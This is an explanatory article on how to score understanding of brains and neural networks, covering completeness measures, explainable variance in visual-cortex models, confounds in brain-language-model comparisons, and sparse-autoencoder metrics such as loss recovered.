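# Do we have a measure of how much is understood about a brain or a neural network?

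## What must a measure of understanding specify?

A brain and an artificial neural network both consist of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Scientists can record much of what the units do without knowing how the whole system produces its behaviour. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have developed scores for how much of such a system they can explain. Most of these scores are percentages, and they differ widely.

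In October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in a large language model have one main job. The same month, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center reportedly replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

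The two men counted different things. Cammarata judged whether each neuron had a role he could name. Hilton's remark was about how a model works as a whole, and the news summary gives his percentage without stating what it is a percentage of. To compare either number with the other, or with any other estimate, we need to know what its author set out to explain, what he counted, which results he took as 0% and 100%, and who had to be able to understand the explanation.

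### Neurons, weights and loss

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends out a brief electrical pulse when their combined effect is strong enough. Neuroscientists often describe its activity by the number of pulses in a given time. An artificial neuron is a calculation that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.5. A common function leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into 0, so this neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.5 for that input. In many current language models, an activation can also be negative. A pole in Cammarata's figure is one of the two signs, since a neuron may take positive values on one sort of text and negative values on another.

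Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. During training, a program measures the network's loss, its average prediction error on example data, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, repeating this many times. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is high when it gives little probability to the token that actually comes next.

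Nobody writes down the method a trained network uses to do its job. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, said in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that language models are "almost grown", and that their makers have only shown them tasks and had them improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, likewise says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

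Access is often an obstacle to understanding brains but not networks, because anyone who holds a network's weights can compute every activation for any input. ABS-CBN's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* quotes Crovella, a Boston University academic, who compared this to having an instrument on every neuron and said the open question is how to interrogate what the instruments record. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, objects to the phrase "black box" for the same reason. In Harvard Gazette's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, he calls a network a "glass box" because all its weights are visible, although nobody yet knows what they mean.

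The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters are a list of 32 billion numbers. Together with the model's architecture, they determine how it responds to any input, so a person who wants to know what it will do can run it. Running it produces an answer but doesn't explain why the model gave it, and to find out whether a reworded question would get the same answer, she has to run the model again.

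Knowing where a network stores a fact may still leave out much of how the network uses it. Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025) describes a technique in which researchers record activations while a model processes one prompt and insert them while it processes another. They have used it to pinpoint where a model stores certain facts. But even when there is strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, changing a different part can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of that concept.

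### What the percentage is a percentage of

The target is what an explanation has to account for. It may be the responses of neurons in a brain area, the outputs of a language model over ordinary text, a single behaviour such as adding two numbers, or the parts of the network themselves. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to test explanations of AI systems, uses the older terms *explanandum* for the target and *explanans* for the information offered about it. The review sorts the metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups, which gives some idea of how many different quantities researchers have used to grade explanations.

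Two researchers who agree on the target can still count in different units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a technical paper by Cammarata's colleagues under the pseudonym inneratom-ai, followed his essay in November 2026. It reports a test on a type of model that sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Within those sub-networks, the experimenters kept the most strongly active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. With 320 of 4,096 neurons left, about 7.8%, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They had kept very little of the model if we count neurons, but nearly all of it if we measure by loss. They could have done this without knowing what any of the 320 neurons stood for.

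inneratom-ai then turned the test round and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs in order to stay within that same 2.9%. Between the smallest and the largest model of the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons per token went up about twentyfold. So a larger Gemma is simpler by one count and far more complicated by the other.

Counting neurons singly also leaves out what they do together. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made this objection to Cammarata's essay, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. A neuron that recognises pointed objects, in his deliberately odd example, could belong to a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs of neurons. A researcher who had named every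 neuron would have covered all of the first number and possibly none of the second. (Most of the pairs presumably do nothing of interest, but somebody would have to find out which ones.)

A score also depends on who or what has to grasp the explanation. In 2023 Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. The network was the same, but he had different tools, help from newer AI systems, and a different standard for what counts as a single meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns for similar reasons against reading the move from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like gain. He also quotes Cammarata's remark that calling a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things, is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

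The recipient of an explanation may be a layperson, a specialist or a program that checks it automatically, and an explanation can satisfy one and fail another. Dembinsky and colleagues separate tests on people from automatic tests because an explanation's plausibility to a human reader need not correspond to its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the system does. They illustrate the problem with heatmaps, which mark the regions of an image that supposedly determined how a model classified it. When the map highlights an irrelevant region, a viewer cannot tell whether the model relied on that region or the map misrepresents a model that works well. A map that highlights the expected region may also misrepresent the model.

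### Baseline and ceiling

A measure of understanding must specify what counts as 0% and what counts as 100%. Economists have worked out a general way to set both for theories of human behaviour. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that accuracy alone is hard to interpret. An accuracy of 55% is very good for predicting from past returns whether a stock will rise or fall, but would be very poor for predicting the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the sun and the other planets. Past returns contain only a small part of the information that moves a stock price, so even the best rule based on them alone will often be wrong.

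They therefore compare a theory with two other predictors. One is the baseline, an uninformed rule such as guessing at random. The other is the ceiling, the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information. With error as the measure of failure, the general formula is:

coverage = (baseline error − explanation's error) / (baseline error − lowest attainable error)

One measure divides the improvement that an explanation makes on a baseline by the largest improvement possible. Economists call this ratio completeness. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2022) defines it as the fraction of the predictable variation that a model captures, so a model is not penalized for failing to predict noise.

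Nobody observes the lowest attainable error directly, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a method they call Table Lookup. They split the data into ten parts and use nine to fill in a table. The table has one row for every combination of features that occurs, and each row holds the single prediction that gives the smallest error. They then test the table on the tenth part, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. The method needs many observations for every row. With sparse data, the table predicts badly and the estimate of the lowest attainable error is too high.

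In one of their cases, Cumulative Prospect Theory, a well-known model of how people weigh risks, was used to predict the sure sum of money that people consider equal in value to a given lottery. Its mean squared error was 67.38, yet it was 95% complete, because people name different sums for the same lottery and no rule that uses only the lottery can predict those differences. The best model they used for the mistakes people make when imitating a random sequence was only 24% complete. Predictions about the lotteries can improve little unless someone measures new features, whereas the existing data on random sequences contain plenty of regularity that a better theory could capture.

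An invented example shows how much the choice of endpoints affects coverage. If the baseline error is 10, the lowest attainable error is 2 and the explanation's error is 4, the explanation removes 6 of the 8 removable units of error, so its coverage is 75%. With a less naive baseline, whose error is 6, the same explanation removes 2 of 4 removable units, and its coverage is 50%. Keeping the first baseline but wrongly assuming that perfect prediction is possible would give 6 out of 10, or 60%. Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. With the first pair of endpoints, an explanation with an error of 11 would score −12.5%, because it does worse than the uninformed guess.

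The formula applies to brains and networks once someone specifies its terms. For a recorded brain cell, the baseline might be its average response, whatever the animal sees. For a language model, it might be the same model with some part disabled. The ceiling is usually easier to set for an artificial network, because the intact network can serve as the ceiling. A brain cell responds somewhat differently each time the same picture appears, so experimenters have to estimate how much of its response is predictable.

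The score also depends on the choice of test cases. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the same model's completeness varied between sets of experiments, and the experimenter chooses which lotteries or games to run. Similarly, whoever tests an explanation of a language model chooses the texts used in the test.

A high completeness score doesn't show that a model explains anything. In the random-sequence problem, the features are strings of seven zeros and ones, so the lookup table has 128 rows. It is 100% complete by construction, but it doesn't explain why people misjudge chance. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a second measure, restrictiveness, which is low when a model could have fitted almost any data. Fitting real behaviour counts for more if the theory would have failed to fit most hypothetical behaviour. More complete models seem to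 be less restrictive, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025). The original completeness measure scores a theory at its best-fitting settings, chosen after the data are in. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead proposes scoring the whole range of predictions to which the theory gives weight, so a theory scores lower if most of its settings fit badly.

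### Predicting, describing and grasping

Even with these corrections, completeness measures prediction, and people who say they understand a system usually mean more than that. A schoolchild who can add could almost perfectly predict the outputs of a small network that adds two-digit numbers, while knowing nothing about the network. A researcher might label the network's neurons, and find that one responds to even numbers and another to sums above 100, but be unable to say how those responses lead to the answer 83. A colleague might be able to follow the calculation from the inputs through the neurons to the output, and predict which sums would go wrong if someone removed a particular neuron.

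All three could claim to understand the network, but we could learn little about the others from a percentage for one of them. The schoolchild would score high on the coverage formula if the target were the network's outputs. The labeller's score would be a share of neurons, like Cammarata's 90%. But the labeller might not be able to predict the outputs, since, as Hindustan Times notes, understanding how part of a network functions does not always allow engineers to predict what the model will do. The colleague knows how the parts produce the outputs. Barez and colleagues call the absence of this knowledge in large models the "interpretability gap", and Hilton's reported phrase, "inner workings", suggests that he meant this kind of knowledge. It is also the hardest of the three to score, because a complete list of named neurons can still leave out the steps that connect them.

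## How much of a brain area's activity can models predict?

Neuroscientists have worked out baselines and ceilings most carefully for vision, especially in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the brain's outer layer to receive signals from the eyes. Many V1 neurons respond best to an edge at a certain angle in one small part of the scene, and experimenters can record the neurons' responses while showing an animal thousands of pictures. In the mid-2000s, two researchers estimated that about 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. In 2025, another group built models that account for 71% of the "explainable variance" in V1 neurons of mice. Models of V1 improved a great deal in between, but comparing the two figures doesn't show by how much, because they are percentages of different quantities.

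### Signal and noise in one neuron

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread, as the average squared distance from their mean. For example, a neuron might respond with 12 and 8 pulses to two showings of one picture, and with 6 and 2 to two showings of another. The four responses have a mean of 7 and a variance of 13. Each response lies 2 pulses from the mean for its picture, which accounts for 4 of the variance. The remaining 9 comes from the difference between the pictures.

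A model that receives only the picture has to make the same prediction both times, so it can never account for the 4. Researchers call that part noise and the other 9 the explainable variance. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, define the term the same way for brain scans, as the fraction of the variance that is consistent when the same stimulus repeats. (Two showings per picture give only a rough estimate of the noise, so real experiments usually include more.)

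Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, whose models reached the 71%, start by calculating how much of a neuron's variance is explainable at all:

fraction of explainable variance = (total variance − noise variance) / total variance

They then calculate how much of that part the model explains:

fraction of explainable variance explained = 1 − (model's mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

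Suppose a neuron's responses have a total variance of 10, of which 6 is noise. The other 4, or 40% of the total, is explainable. A model that explains 3 units explains 30% of the total variance and leaves a mean squared error of 7. Its score is 1 − (7 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 75% of the explainable variance. This score is the completeness ratio that Fudenberg and colleagues use for economic theories, with the neuron's mean response as the baseline and the noise variance as the lowest attainable error.

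Many experimenters average the responses to repeated showings before they score a model. Averaging over ten showings leaves the explainable variance at 4 but cuts the noise variance from 6 to 0.6, so the total falls to 4.6. Our model still explains 3 units, which is now 65% of the total. The same predictions for the same neuron can therefore explain 30% or 65% of the variance, depending on whether the experimenters averaged the responses first.

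A fair score also requires testing the model on pictures that were not used to fit it. Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that a model with many adjustable settings can fit the noise in its training data, and then it predicts those data well but new data badly.

### The neurons that drop out

Dividing by the explainable variance makes the score unreliable when a neuron has very little of it. If a neuron's total variance is 10 and its noise variance is 9.9, the explainable part is 0.1. Slightly overestimating the noise, at 9.95, halves the explainable part and doubles the model's score. Researchers therefore usually set a minimum. Du and colleagues, following earlier studies, kept only neurons in which more than 15% of the variance was explainable. Of the 29,608 neurons they recorded in six mice, 14,504 (49%) met this threshold, and the 71% score covers only those neurons.

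Such a rule can raise the reported score without any change in the model. Suppose the neuron from our example has a neighbour with the same total variance of 10 but a noise variance of 9, and the model explains 0.2 of the remaining 1 unit. The model scores 75% on the first neuron and 20% on the neighbour, an average of 47.5%. Only 10% of the neighbour's variance is explainable, so the 15% rule removes the neighbour and the average rises to 75%. The rule raises the score whenever the model does worse on the neurons removed than on the rest, which is probably the usual case because noisier neurons also give the model poorer data to learn from.

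There is a good reason for the rule, and Du and colleagues state it openly. But the 71% excludes half the recorded neurons and the noise in the rest, so it is not a share of everything V1 does. For a neuron just above the cut-off, 71% of the explainable variance is about 11% of the total variance.

### The other 85%

Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated how much of V1's activity standard models explain, treating neurons that experimenters had not adequately sampled as unexplained. Olshausen's *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* presents the estimate as the product of two shares. Experimenters had adequately sampled about 40% of the neurons in V1, and the models explained 30% to 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the shares gives 12% to 16%, which leaves about 85% unexplained.

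The 40% is itself an estimate. Experimenters find cells by lowering a thin electrode into the brain and detecting electrical pulses, so they are likely to miss cells whose pulses are small (5% to 10% of the population, by Olshausen's estimate), cells that don't respond to the pictures shown (another 5% to 10%) and cells that seldom fire (50% to 60%). These groups overlap, and Olshausen called 40% a generous figure for the share of cells that remain.

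Most of the missing cells are in the group that seldom fires, and Olshausen inferred the size of that group from the brain's energy supply. Pulses use a lot of energy, and studies of energy consumption suggested that the average neuron in the primate cortex could sustain only about one per second. Yet many published recordings came from cells that fired much faster than that even without a stimulus. Olshausen assumed an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which most neurons are slow and a few are fast. If the average is one pulse per second, 63% of neurons fire less than once a second. If the average is four, only 22% do, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed average.

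Some later measurements suggest that neurons are more active. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, flashed natural scenes at anaesthetized ferrets and found a median rate of 4.1 pulses per second, slightly above what the energy argument predicts. Half of their 89 neurons responded to more than a quarter of the images, and 13% responded to fewer than one image in twenty. This is some evidence against the idea that a large majority of neurons are almost silent, although the sample includes only cells the experimenters managed to find, so it could have the same bias that worried Olshausen.

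The multiplication gives a score of zero to every neuron that experimenters had missed, though the standard model might have predicted some of them fairly well. Olshausen described the 30% to 40% as a share of the response variance, but it is unclear whether he meant the total variance or only the explainable variance, which excludes noise. If he meant the total, part of the 85% is noise that no model of the picture could predict. Olshausen and Field wrote that "as much as" 85% of V1's function was unaccounted for, and the figure is easier to defend as an upper estimate of how much is not understood than as a measurement.

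They had other reasons for thinking that scientists knew less about V1 than the textbooks implied. Most of what researchers believed about its neurons came from showing animals bars, spots and gratings. Researchers can't test every possible picture instead, because even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than 10^100 possible versions. Neurons are also nonlinear, so their response to two things together may differ from the sum of their responses to each. This means that even a complete set of measurements with bars and spots doesn't determine how they respond to a photograph of a forest.

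They partly blamed journals for the problem with theories, because editors like a tidy story and investigators therefore tend to show where a theory works and leave out where it fails. The best-known theory divided V1 neurons into simple cells, which respond to a bright or dark edge in a particular position, and complex cells, which still respond if the edge shifts or its bright and dark sides are swapped. By the early 2000s, several studies had suggested that these might be the ends of a continuum and that the division into two classes came from how people analysed their data.

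Olshausen and Field also thought that recording one neuron at a time hid much of what determines its response. In the layer of V1 that receives signals from the eyes, less than 5% of the excitatory input comes from the relay station that passes those signals on, and most of the rest comes from other neurons in the cortex. One study that Olshausen cites found that the ongoing activity of the surrounding population could account for 80% of the variance in a single neuron's responses. When experimenters showed animals films of natural scenes, the standard models missed some bursts of activity altogether and predicted others that didn't occur.

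### What the experts concluded in 2005

Olshausen put this case in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005), a review he wrote with Carandini, Demb and five others, all of whom had built and tested models of their own. They agreed that scientists would know what the visual system does when they could predict its response to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. They disagreed about how close anyone had come to that.

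Models predicted activity best near the eye. Jonathan Demb described a model of a retinal cell that takes a weighted sum of recent light levels and passes the sum through a fixed curve. It captured 81% of the variance in the cell's average response over 20 repeats of a flickering spot. But he warned that the model would soon fail if the experimenter changed almost anything about the stimulus. For instance, a rise in contrast makes the cell less sensitive and quicker to respond, so the old weights no longer fit.

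David Tolhurst took a hopeful view of V1's simple cells. His group had shown ferrets 500 photographs and predicted the cells' responses with a purely linear model, a weighted sum of the light in different parts of the photograph. For one cell, the predictions correlated with its average responses at 0.73, which means the model explained about 53% of the variance (0.73 squared). He acknowledged that this was their best cell. He argued that the linear model's failures bothered theorists who wanted a few lines of elegant code, but didn't amount to a failure to understand the visual cortex.

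For complex cells, a model's success depended on what it had to predict. Yang Dan reported that a model built from cat recordings predicted a neuron's preferred edge angle with an average error of only 3.6 degrees. But when the same model predicted responses to natural images, its correlations were far below the estimated ceiling for most cells.

The most frequently quoted estimate comes from Jack Gallant. His group's models, tested on films imitating natural viewing, predicted about 20% of the total variance in V1 neurons. After a later study measured the noise, he put the best estimate at about 40% of the explainable variance. He wrote that "most of the knowable is still unknown" in V4, an area further along the visual pathway, where a preliminary figure was about 10%.

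Gallant and Olshausen started from much the same recordings, but Gallant estimated that 60% was unexplained and Olshausen estimated 85%, largely because Olshausen included the neurons that nobody had recorded. Gallant expected a more sophisticated treatment of time to improve a model's predictions, whereas Olshausen thought that no adjustment to a model of single neurons would be enough, and that a model would have to include the activity of many neurons at once.

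Nobody had yet built a V1 model with all the nonlinear mechanisms known from separate experiments and tested it on natural films. The joint conclusions therefore left open whether the low scores meant that important mechanisms were still undiscovered or only that nobody had combined the known ones. Carandini and colleagues also complained that researchers could not compare their models. Some groups used still photographs and others films, and some predicted individual pulses and others average rates. Their scores included correlations, shares of total variance and shares of explainable variance.

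### Larger samples and better models

The Allen Institute for Brain Science later ran the sort of broad survey that Olshausen had called for, which Saskia de Vries and colleagues published in 2020. They recorded about 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, and fewer than 10% responded as textbook models describe, according to Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but in more specialized ways than those models predict. The rest were active but didn't respond reliably to any of the stimuli.

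De Vries didn't think the earlier work was a mistake. The neurons it described exist, she told the Allen Institute, but they are "a very small fraction of all neurons in the cortex." Researchers had also known about the less specific neurons, but were surprised that they were the majority. The survey supports the suspicion that earlier samples were unrepresentative, at least in mice. It doesn't confirm the 85%, because a neuron that didn't respond to any stimulus in the experiment may respond to one that wasn't included.

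Du and colleagues focused on the neurons that do respond. They showed each mouse between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images, each for a fifteenth of a second, while a microscope recorded each neuron's glow, which brightens when the neuron fires. They set aside 500 images for testing and showed each one up to ten times to estimate the noise.

On these recordings, the older kinds of model did poorly. A model made of Gabor filters, which are mathematical edge detectors with a preferred angle and width, explained 21% of the explainable variance. A linear-nonlinear model, of the same general kind as Demb's, explained 31%. A four-layer convolutional neural network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image and passes the results to the next layer, explained 73%.

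Much of the progress seems to have come from better data. Earlier work on different mouse recordings reported 44%. When Du and colleagues trained the baseline network from that work on their own recordings, it reached 68%. They had about 30,000 training images, compared with about 5,000 in the earlier work, and a better fluorescent indicator. Recording more neurons made almost no difference to how well the network predicted each one. The 44% score may therefore be due to too few training images as much as to a lack of good modeling ideas.

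They then removed parts from the network as long as its score stayed about the same. Two layers did nearly as well as four, at 71%. The first layer needed only 16 filters, most of which looked like edge or spot detectors, while the second needed 320 when one network predicted all the neurons. When they gave each neuron its own network, called a minimodel, the second layer needed an average of only 32 filters and the score stayed at 71%. The same procedure on an older set of 166 monkey neurons gave 56%, with an average of only 7 filters in the second layer. The previous best model of those neurons had scored 50% with a much deeper network.

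Du and colleagues also used the minimodels to study why some V1 neurons respond similarly to different views of one texture, such as different patches of the same bark. In the minimodels, this tolerance appeared almost entirely at the last step, where the model pools its second-layer filters over an area of the image and adds them up. They could not have learned this from the larger network's 73% score alone. The usual theory is that tolerance builds up gradually from layer to layer, but Du and colleagues predict from their result that the inputs to a V1 neuron show little of it. New sensors may allow someone to test this prediction.

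If we apply Olshausen and Field's arithmetic to the new study, 49% of the neurons times 71% of the variance is about 35%, so roughly two-thirds of the recorded population's activity would still be unexplained. This calculation leaves out the cells that weren't recorded, since the mice expressed the indicator only in excitatory neurons and the microscope recorded no deeper than about a quarter of a millimetre. The 35% is more than double the 15% of twenty years earlier, though the animals, pictures and denominators differ. The new study also used still images, so it doesn't answer Carandini and colleagues' question about natural films.

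Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a large network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. With a little additional data, the network could predict the activity of neurons in new mice. It also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli it had not been trained on, such as noise patterns and fields of dots moving together.

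Testing a model on a new class of stimuli is stricter than testing it on new pictures of a familiar kind. In Gallant's earlier experiments, a model fitted to one class of stimuli predicted responses within that class better than responses to another. A network fitted to responses to forests that also predicts responses to moving dots is closer to predicting responses to "arbitrary stimuli", even if it predicts no higher a percentage of the activity than a network tested only on forests.

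### One experimenter's noise

In all these scores, noise means any variation in activity between showings of the same picture. But a mouse may be running during one showing and sitting still during the next. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues and, separately, Musall and colleagues found that running and facial movements predict a good deal of the activity across the mouse cortex, including variation that experimenters had been averaging away as noise.

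Syeda, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a better tool for measuring this, called *Facemap*. It tracks points on a mouse's eyes, whiskers and nose in a video, and a neural network uses their movements to predict the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. The researchers recorded in complete darkness, with no pictures to repeat, so a ceiling based on repeated pictures would have put the explainable variance at zero and counted all the neurons' activity as noise.

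They needed a different ceiling, so they estimated how well one could predict each neuron's activity from the other neurons recorded at the same moment. In visual cortex, this explainable variance was 9.4% of the total. Facial movements explained 4.1% of the total, which averaged 43.2% of the explainable variance across recordings. In the areas for touch and movement, they explained 48.8% of the explainable variance. When the network received a compressed version of the whole video instead of the tracked points, the visual cortex score rose to 50.4%, but these inputs are harder to interpret.

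A mouse's face predicts only 4.1% of a particular neuron's activity in the next 300 milliseconds, but 43.2% of the activity that the neuron shares with its neighbours. Neither figure measures how much of the remaining 90.6%, which the neuron does not share, is truly random. Some of it comes from the microscope, and some may depend on things that nobody recorded.

Our example neuron had a total variance of 10, of which 6 was noise and 4 was explainable, and the model explained 3 of those 4. Suppose the mouse's running speed accounts for 2 of the 6 units of noise. Once the experimenter records the speed, the explainable variance rises to 6, and the score of the same model, which uses only the picture, drops from 75% to 50%. A model that also used the speed perfectly would explain 5 of the 6 units, or 83%. The first model's score fell because the experimenter learned more about the neuron, although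 neither the neuron nor the model changed.

Du and colleagues' mice could run on a floating ball throughout the experiment, so any effect of running that varied between showings of the same stimulus counts as noise in their analysis. Wang and colleagues gave their network the animal's running and pupil size as inputs, so it could explain some of the variation that would otherwise count as noise. Du and colleagues note that these behavioral signals don't appear to be present in monkey V1, so the problem may be smaller in monkeys. In mice, at least, explaining 100% of the explainable variance means making the best possible prediction from whatever the experimenter chose to record.

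### Language models and brain scans

Some of the highest scores come from recordings of people reading. Most of these recordings use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain a great many neurons. Researchers give the same sentences to a person in the scanner and to a language model. They then fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict the signal in each voxel, and test it on sentences they didn't use in the fit.

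*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with human brain recordings in this way. The best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences in some datasets. The study estimated the explainable variance by how well a participant's responses could be predicted from those of the other participants. It therefore excluded anything peculiar to one person's brain, even if it would have recurred every time that person read the sentence. Oddly, models with random weights, which had learned no language, also scored well above zero.

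In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three datasets to find out why the models predicted brain activity. Part of the reason was how researchers had divided the data. Scanner signals change slowly, so readings taken close together tend to be alike. When readings are randomly assigned to the training and test sets, many test readings have close neighbours in the training set. With this kind of split, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did, and it accounted for most of the variance they explained.

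They then held out whole stretches of text and focused on the dataset in which people read short passages. In that dataset, a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for everything the untrained models had predicted. Those two properties, together with fixed numerical representations of individual words, accounted for most of what the trained models had predicted. Sensitivity to context added only a little. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds*.

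The standard way to separate such contributions is to fit a joint model, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe. Suppose 50 units of variance in a voxel are explainable, and a language model explains 40 of them, for a score of 80%. Length, position and word identity alone explain 36. If the two sets of features together explain 42, the language model adds 6 units to what the simple features explain, or 43% of the 14 explainable units they left over.

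Both percentages are correct. The 80% is measured against the usual baseline, which always predicts the voxel's mean response. Testing the claim that language models process sentences as brains do requires the tougher baseline, because a voxel could respond more to long sentences for reasons unrelated to their meaning. van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, compares such predictions to reading a car's speed from its speedometer, which works very well but involves no part of the engine.

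## How much of a language model's performance do extracted features preserve?

Researchers can replace the activations of one layer in an artificial network with an approximation and let the rest of the network continue from there, which nobody can do in a mouse's brain. If the network then predicts text almost as well as before, the approximation has preserved most of what the layer passed on.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The approximation preserved 98.2% of the model's performance by the usual score, but by the score they preferred, it reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute (the total calculation used in training).

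### From neurons to features

These approximations consist of features, which are properties that a network represents, either of the text or of the computation. Researchers turned to features because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

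One suspected cause of neurons with several meanings is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is represented by its own combination of neurons, and the combinations seldom interfere as long as few features are active at once. Training can also favour a neuron with two meanings because it lowers the model's loss. For example, a model might have a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common situations to distinguish, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on only in the first situation, the model can predict that word with certainty but must split its prediction among three words in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on in the first two situations, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and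 colleagues concluded from this, and from failed attempts to train models with single-meaning neurons, that forcing most neurons to stay inactive would not give each one a single meaning.

They used a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second, smaller network that someone trains on the activations of the first. Its encoder has one artificial neuron for each feature, with an output that is never negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features:

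activations ≈ constant + f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + …

Here f₁ is how active the first feature is, f₂ the second, and so on. Training lowers the sum of two quantities:

training loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises feature activations. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three feature directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the pair exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third. The penalty is 7λ using the first two directions and 5λ using the third, so training favours the single feature over the two that each copy one neuron.

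This penalty also shrinks the value of every active feature, which makes the reconstructions too small. Gao and colleagues avoided that with TopK, which keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero. The experimenter then chooses the number of active features directly, and training only has to lower the reconstruction error.

Training doesn't assign meanings to the features, so somebody has to label them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude examples of text on which a feature was active, had it write an explanation, and tested whether it could predict the feature's activity on new text from the explanation alone. They also had one member of the team score how interpretable features and neurons were, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team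 considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

One of the extracted features responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron had the same function.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

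The fraction of variance an autoencoder explains is its score on the coverage formula when the target is the activations. The baseline always predicts the average activation, and the ceiling is a perfect reconstruction.

A program that copied the activations would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so the percentage is informative only together with the number of features active at a time. In the extreme case, even both numbers aren't enough. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything using just one at a time, by keeping a separate feature for every possible set of activations. It would be a lookup table, much like the one that scores 100% on the economists' completeness measure.

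Loss recovered has the model's predictions as its target. The baseline is usually the loss when experimenters set the activations to zero, and the ceiling is the loss of the intact model:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − intact loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 when it is intact, 7.0 when one layer's activations are all set to zero, and 3.2 when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The reconstruction recovers 3.8 of the 4.0 units of loss that zeroing adds, or 95%. If the baseline were instead the layer's average activations, and the loss rose only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would recover 0.8 of 1.0 units, or 80%.

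The damage also depends on where the experimenters put the zeros. Bricken and colleagues zeroed a block of neurons that the rest of the model's signals can bypass. Gao and colleagues worked on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Zeros there block all information about the text, so the loss becomes very high. Gao and colleagues warn that even a poor explanation of the model's behaviour can then get a high score, which is why they put their own 98.2% in a footnote.

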